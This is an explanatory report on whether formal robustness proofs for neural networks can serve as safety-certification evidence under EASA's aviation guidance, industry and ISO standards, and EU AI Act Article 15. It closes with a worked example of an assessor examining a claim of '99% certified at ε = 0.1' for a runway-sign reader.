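Before a system is used, a regulator has to decide whether the manufacturer's evidence, which could include a robustness certificate, is good enough. Ladner and colleagues call formal guarantees essential for certifying safety-critical systems. European aviation regulators are interested in such proofs, but they also ask many questions that a proof about small input changes cannot answer.

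### A proof about worn bearings

The best-documented official trial is ForMuLA ("Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance"), a project by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace. They published the project's report in April 2023. Formal methods are techniques for mathematical proof, including the verifiers described earlier. Learning assurance is the process of showing that a trained model does what it should. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the network in the trial estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, for use in maintenance on the ground.

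The network's output is a length of time, so there is no wrong class to rule out, and engineers have to decide what counts as an error. The verification competition includes networks for the same task, and Kaulen and colleagues list three kinds of requirement for them:

- Robustness: a small change in the readings must not change the estimate by more than a set amount.
- Monotonicity: if the readings shift in the direction of more wear, the estimated life must not go up. The competition uses shifts of 5% to 20%.
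- If-then rules: when the readings are within certain ranges, the estimate must be within a certain range too.

*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) describes how to check such requirements by first calculating bounds on the output, then using simulation to look for violations. Suppose the network predicts 200 hours for a bearing, and changing each reading by up to 5% must not move the estimate by more than 10 hours. If the bounds are 193 and 208 hours, the requirement holds. If the upper bound is 213, the true maximum may still be below 210, so the next step is to simulate many changes to the readings. If none of them breaks the requirement, the case stays undecided.

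The requirements are meant to hold for every possible input, but Kirov and colleagues checked them only around the points in their test dataset. They left it to future work to show how well these local proofs substitute for a proof of the general requirement. The proofs also don't show that the estimates are right. A network that overestimated every bearing's life by 50 hours could pass the first two requirements, and only a comparison with bearings of known life would reveal the error.

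EASA concluded that formal methods, supported by statistical methods, can provide evidence of stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It did not recommend a particular tool, and said the methods need further development before they can handle models with many inputs. The trial also involved a fairly low-risk use. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, a paper from November 2026, notes that operators can rely on this kind of health monitoring only for maintenance tasks that do not affect safety.

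### What aviation engineers mean by robustness

Cofer, a Collins researcher, distinguishes three properties in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). The last column of the table applies them to an image classifier with a pixel certificate.

| Property | What the developer has to show | What a proof at ε = 0.1 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The network handles new inputs that fall between its training examples | Very little |
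| Stability | A small change to an input does not cause a large change in the output | Direct evidence, but only around the images checked |
| Robustness | The network copes with inputs near the edge of its intended operating conditions | Nothing, unless those inputs are within 0.1 of an image checked |

*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) notes that a draft aviation standard uses "stability" for what machine-learning researchers call local robustness. An engineer who submits certified accuracy as evidence of robustness may therefore be giving evidence of a different property from the one the regulator asked about.

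Cofer also explains why the usual evidence for aircraft software does not work for neural networks. Developers normally measure how much of the code their tests exercise, but 100% is too easy to reach with a neural network. They also have to trace each part of the code to a requirement, which nobody can do for a single weight. Formal proofs could provide some of the missing evidence.

He suggests starting with two kinds of system. If a failure would have only minor effects, black-box tests of the network might be nearly enough. If a failure could be catastrophic, the network should have only a few sensor inputs with known ranges, which excludes images. In 2023 he did not think complex networks could meet the objectives for the second kind.

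When a network has few inputs, a proof can cover the whole input range, not just the areas around test points. MathWorks, an engineering software company, describes a Collins method that divides this range into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a limit in each one. Four inputs with 20 intervals each would give 160,000 regions, but even a digit image has far too many pixels to divide up this way. The method also needs a known function to compare the network with, and no known function gives the correct label for every image.

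Proofs about low-dimensional systems can also cover behaviour that directly affects safety. Cofer describes a check of a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. Verification showed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. A regulator can immediately see why this matters, but would find it harder to see why a change of 0.1 per pixel does.

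*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) is more pessimistic about formal proofs and proposes statistical certification instead. It claims that exact verification is intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. That limit is too low, since Tjeng and colleagues verified a digit classifier with 48,064 ReLUs almost completely. Its stronger objection is that exact verifiers need the network's weights, which a supplier may not want to share.

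### Aviation rules still in draft

EASA's latest final guidance is Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA's objectives include the stability of both the learning algorithm and the trained model, and ForMuLA examined how proofs could help meet those objectives. By 2023, EASA was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product.

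In June 2026, EASA published a proposed Issue 03 that adds more kinds of AI and systems that work with little or no human involvement. Comments closed in August. EASA is developing the formal rules separately. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). Comments on that proposal closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its replies, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

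Industry is writing its own standard, ARP6983/ED-324, through two engineering bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) call the thing to be assured a "machine learning constituent", which includes both the trained models and the data processing they need to run. For a camera system, this could include the code that crops an image and adjusts its brightness. A proof that starts from the finished 28 by 28 image would not cover that code.

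Cofer's 2023 outline of the standard has four stages. Developers first define the operating conditions and train the model, then verify the trained model, then implement it, and finally show that the implementation keeps the verified properties, including robustness on the actual hardware. Most work on MNIST concerns only the second stage. In a 2026 conference talk, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov described the standard as still in development.

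### Standards for cars and for neural networks in general

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, covers dangerous behaviour caused by faults in AI components or by inadequate outputs. Manufacturers derive requirements for each AI component from the safety requirements of the whole vehicle, then build an argument that the component meets them. The specification's scope sets no pixel distance, value of ε or test dataset. A carmaker could use a certificate of robustness to pixel changes in the argument, but would have to explain which hazard that robustness reduces.

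ISO/IEC 24029-2 deals with formal methods more directly. In this standard, ISO/IEC (2023) set out criteria for four properties of a neural network:

- stability, whether the output stays the same across a set of inputs
- sensitivity, how much the output varies across them
- relevance, which inputs influence the output
- reachability, which states a system can get into when it acts on the network's outputs.

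The standard also covers several types of method, including solvers and analysis that produces interval bounds. Its criteria are not tied to MNIST or to a bound such as 0.1. In a draft of the next part, ISO/IEC define stability as an unchanged output under "specified perturbations", so whoever applies the definition has to choose the perturbations. A proof at either ε = 0.1 or ε = 0.001 could meet this definition.

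### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup systems. Providers must also protect them from attacks. The article names adversarial examples among these attacks and requires measures against them "where appropriate". It does not set a value of ε or a minimum certified accuracy. The European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring these properties.

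The 2026 amendment delayed the rules on high-risk systems so that technical standards could be ready in time. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for certain uses, such as biometrics, employment and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products that other EU laws regulate | 2 August 2028 |

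Systems already in service on these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although it is unclear how this applies to public authorities. The provisions due on 2 December 2026 cover watermarks on AI-generated content and a ban on AI tools for making sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. They do not affect the dates in the table.

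For motor vehicles and civil aviation, the Act relies mainly on each sector's laws to bring in its requirements, so neither date means that Article 15 will apply directly to a car's sign recognition or an aircraft's landing system. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15. The robustness requirements for aircraft will therefore depend largely on EASA's final rules, and those for cars on vehicle law.

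### What "99% certified at ε = 0.1" leaves out

Suppose a company has trained a network to read the numbers on runway signs, so that a cockpit display can warn pilots if they are about to enter the wrong runway. The company tells the assessor that the network is "99% certified at ε = 0.1 on the test set", meaning that a verifier has certified 9,900 of the 10,000 test images.

The assessor would probably begin with the 100 test images outside the verified 99%. Each could be an ordinary misclassification, an image for which the verifier found an adversarial example, or an image on which the verifier timed out. The 99% figure does not distinguish between these cases, though some are much more worrying than others.

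The claim also omits the operating conditions. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants where the boundaries of the intended operational domain are, and whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases. The company would need to state the distances, viewing angles, lighting and weather in which the system should work. Glare that raises a pixel from 0.2 to 1 changes it by far more than the proof covers.

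Next, the company has to justify the choice of 0.1. It might cite camera noise. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.02 and independent in each pixel, the probability of a change above 0.1 is about 1 in 1.7 million per pixel. At least one of the 784 pixels will then exceed the bound in about one image in 2,200, or roughly every two minutes at 20 images per second. Most of these images will still be classified correctly, but the proof does not cover them. If the company chose 0.1 because papers on MNIST use it, the choice gives no information about this camera.

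The test images also have to represent the operating conditions. If the 10,000 images are a random sample, the statistical uncertainty in the 99% is only about 0.2 percentage points. But if the 100 images without a certificate were also the only ones showing wet signs at night, certified accuracy would be 0% in those conditions and 100% in all others. The assessor needs results for each important condition, with enough images in each to support them, and an explanation of how the company selected and labelled the images.

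The proof also has to apply to the code in the aircraft. The company may have changed the network after the proof, for example by compressing it to fit a smaller computer. Rounding can also make the installed version behave differently from the one the company verified. The assessor would ask for the exact version of the network, the image-processing code and the hardware, and for evidence that the verifier is reliable. EASA says AI-based tools may need formal qualification if people rely on their output in safety-related work without checking it independently. The same reasoning applies to a verifier whose proofs nobody else checks.

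Finally, the assessor needs to know what happens when the network is wrong. A camera taking 20 images per second produces 72,000 an hour. If 1% have no certificate, 720 images an hour are uncertified, and some of those may be misread. The certificates do not show how many are misread, whether the errors are consecutive, or how many errors it takes to trigger a false warning or suppress a real one. A satellite navigation position check might catch some of the errors, and so might the pilots, although EASA warns that simply putting a person "in the loop" is not enough.

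The answer could also make the certificate less important. If the display only adds to checks that pilots already make, and safety assessors find that its failure would have minor effects, Cofer's approach for low-criticality systems would rely mainly on black-box tests. The company would need much stronger evidence if the aircraft braked automatically whenever the network read the wrong runway number, and it could not use Cofer's simpler route because the input is an image.
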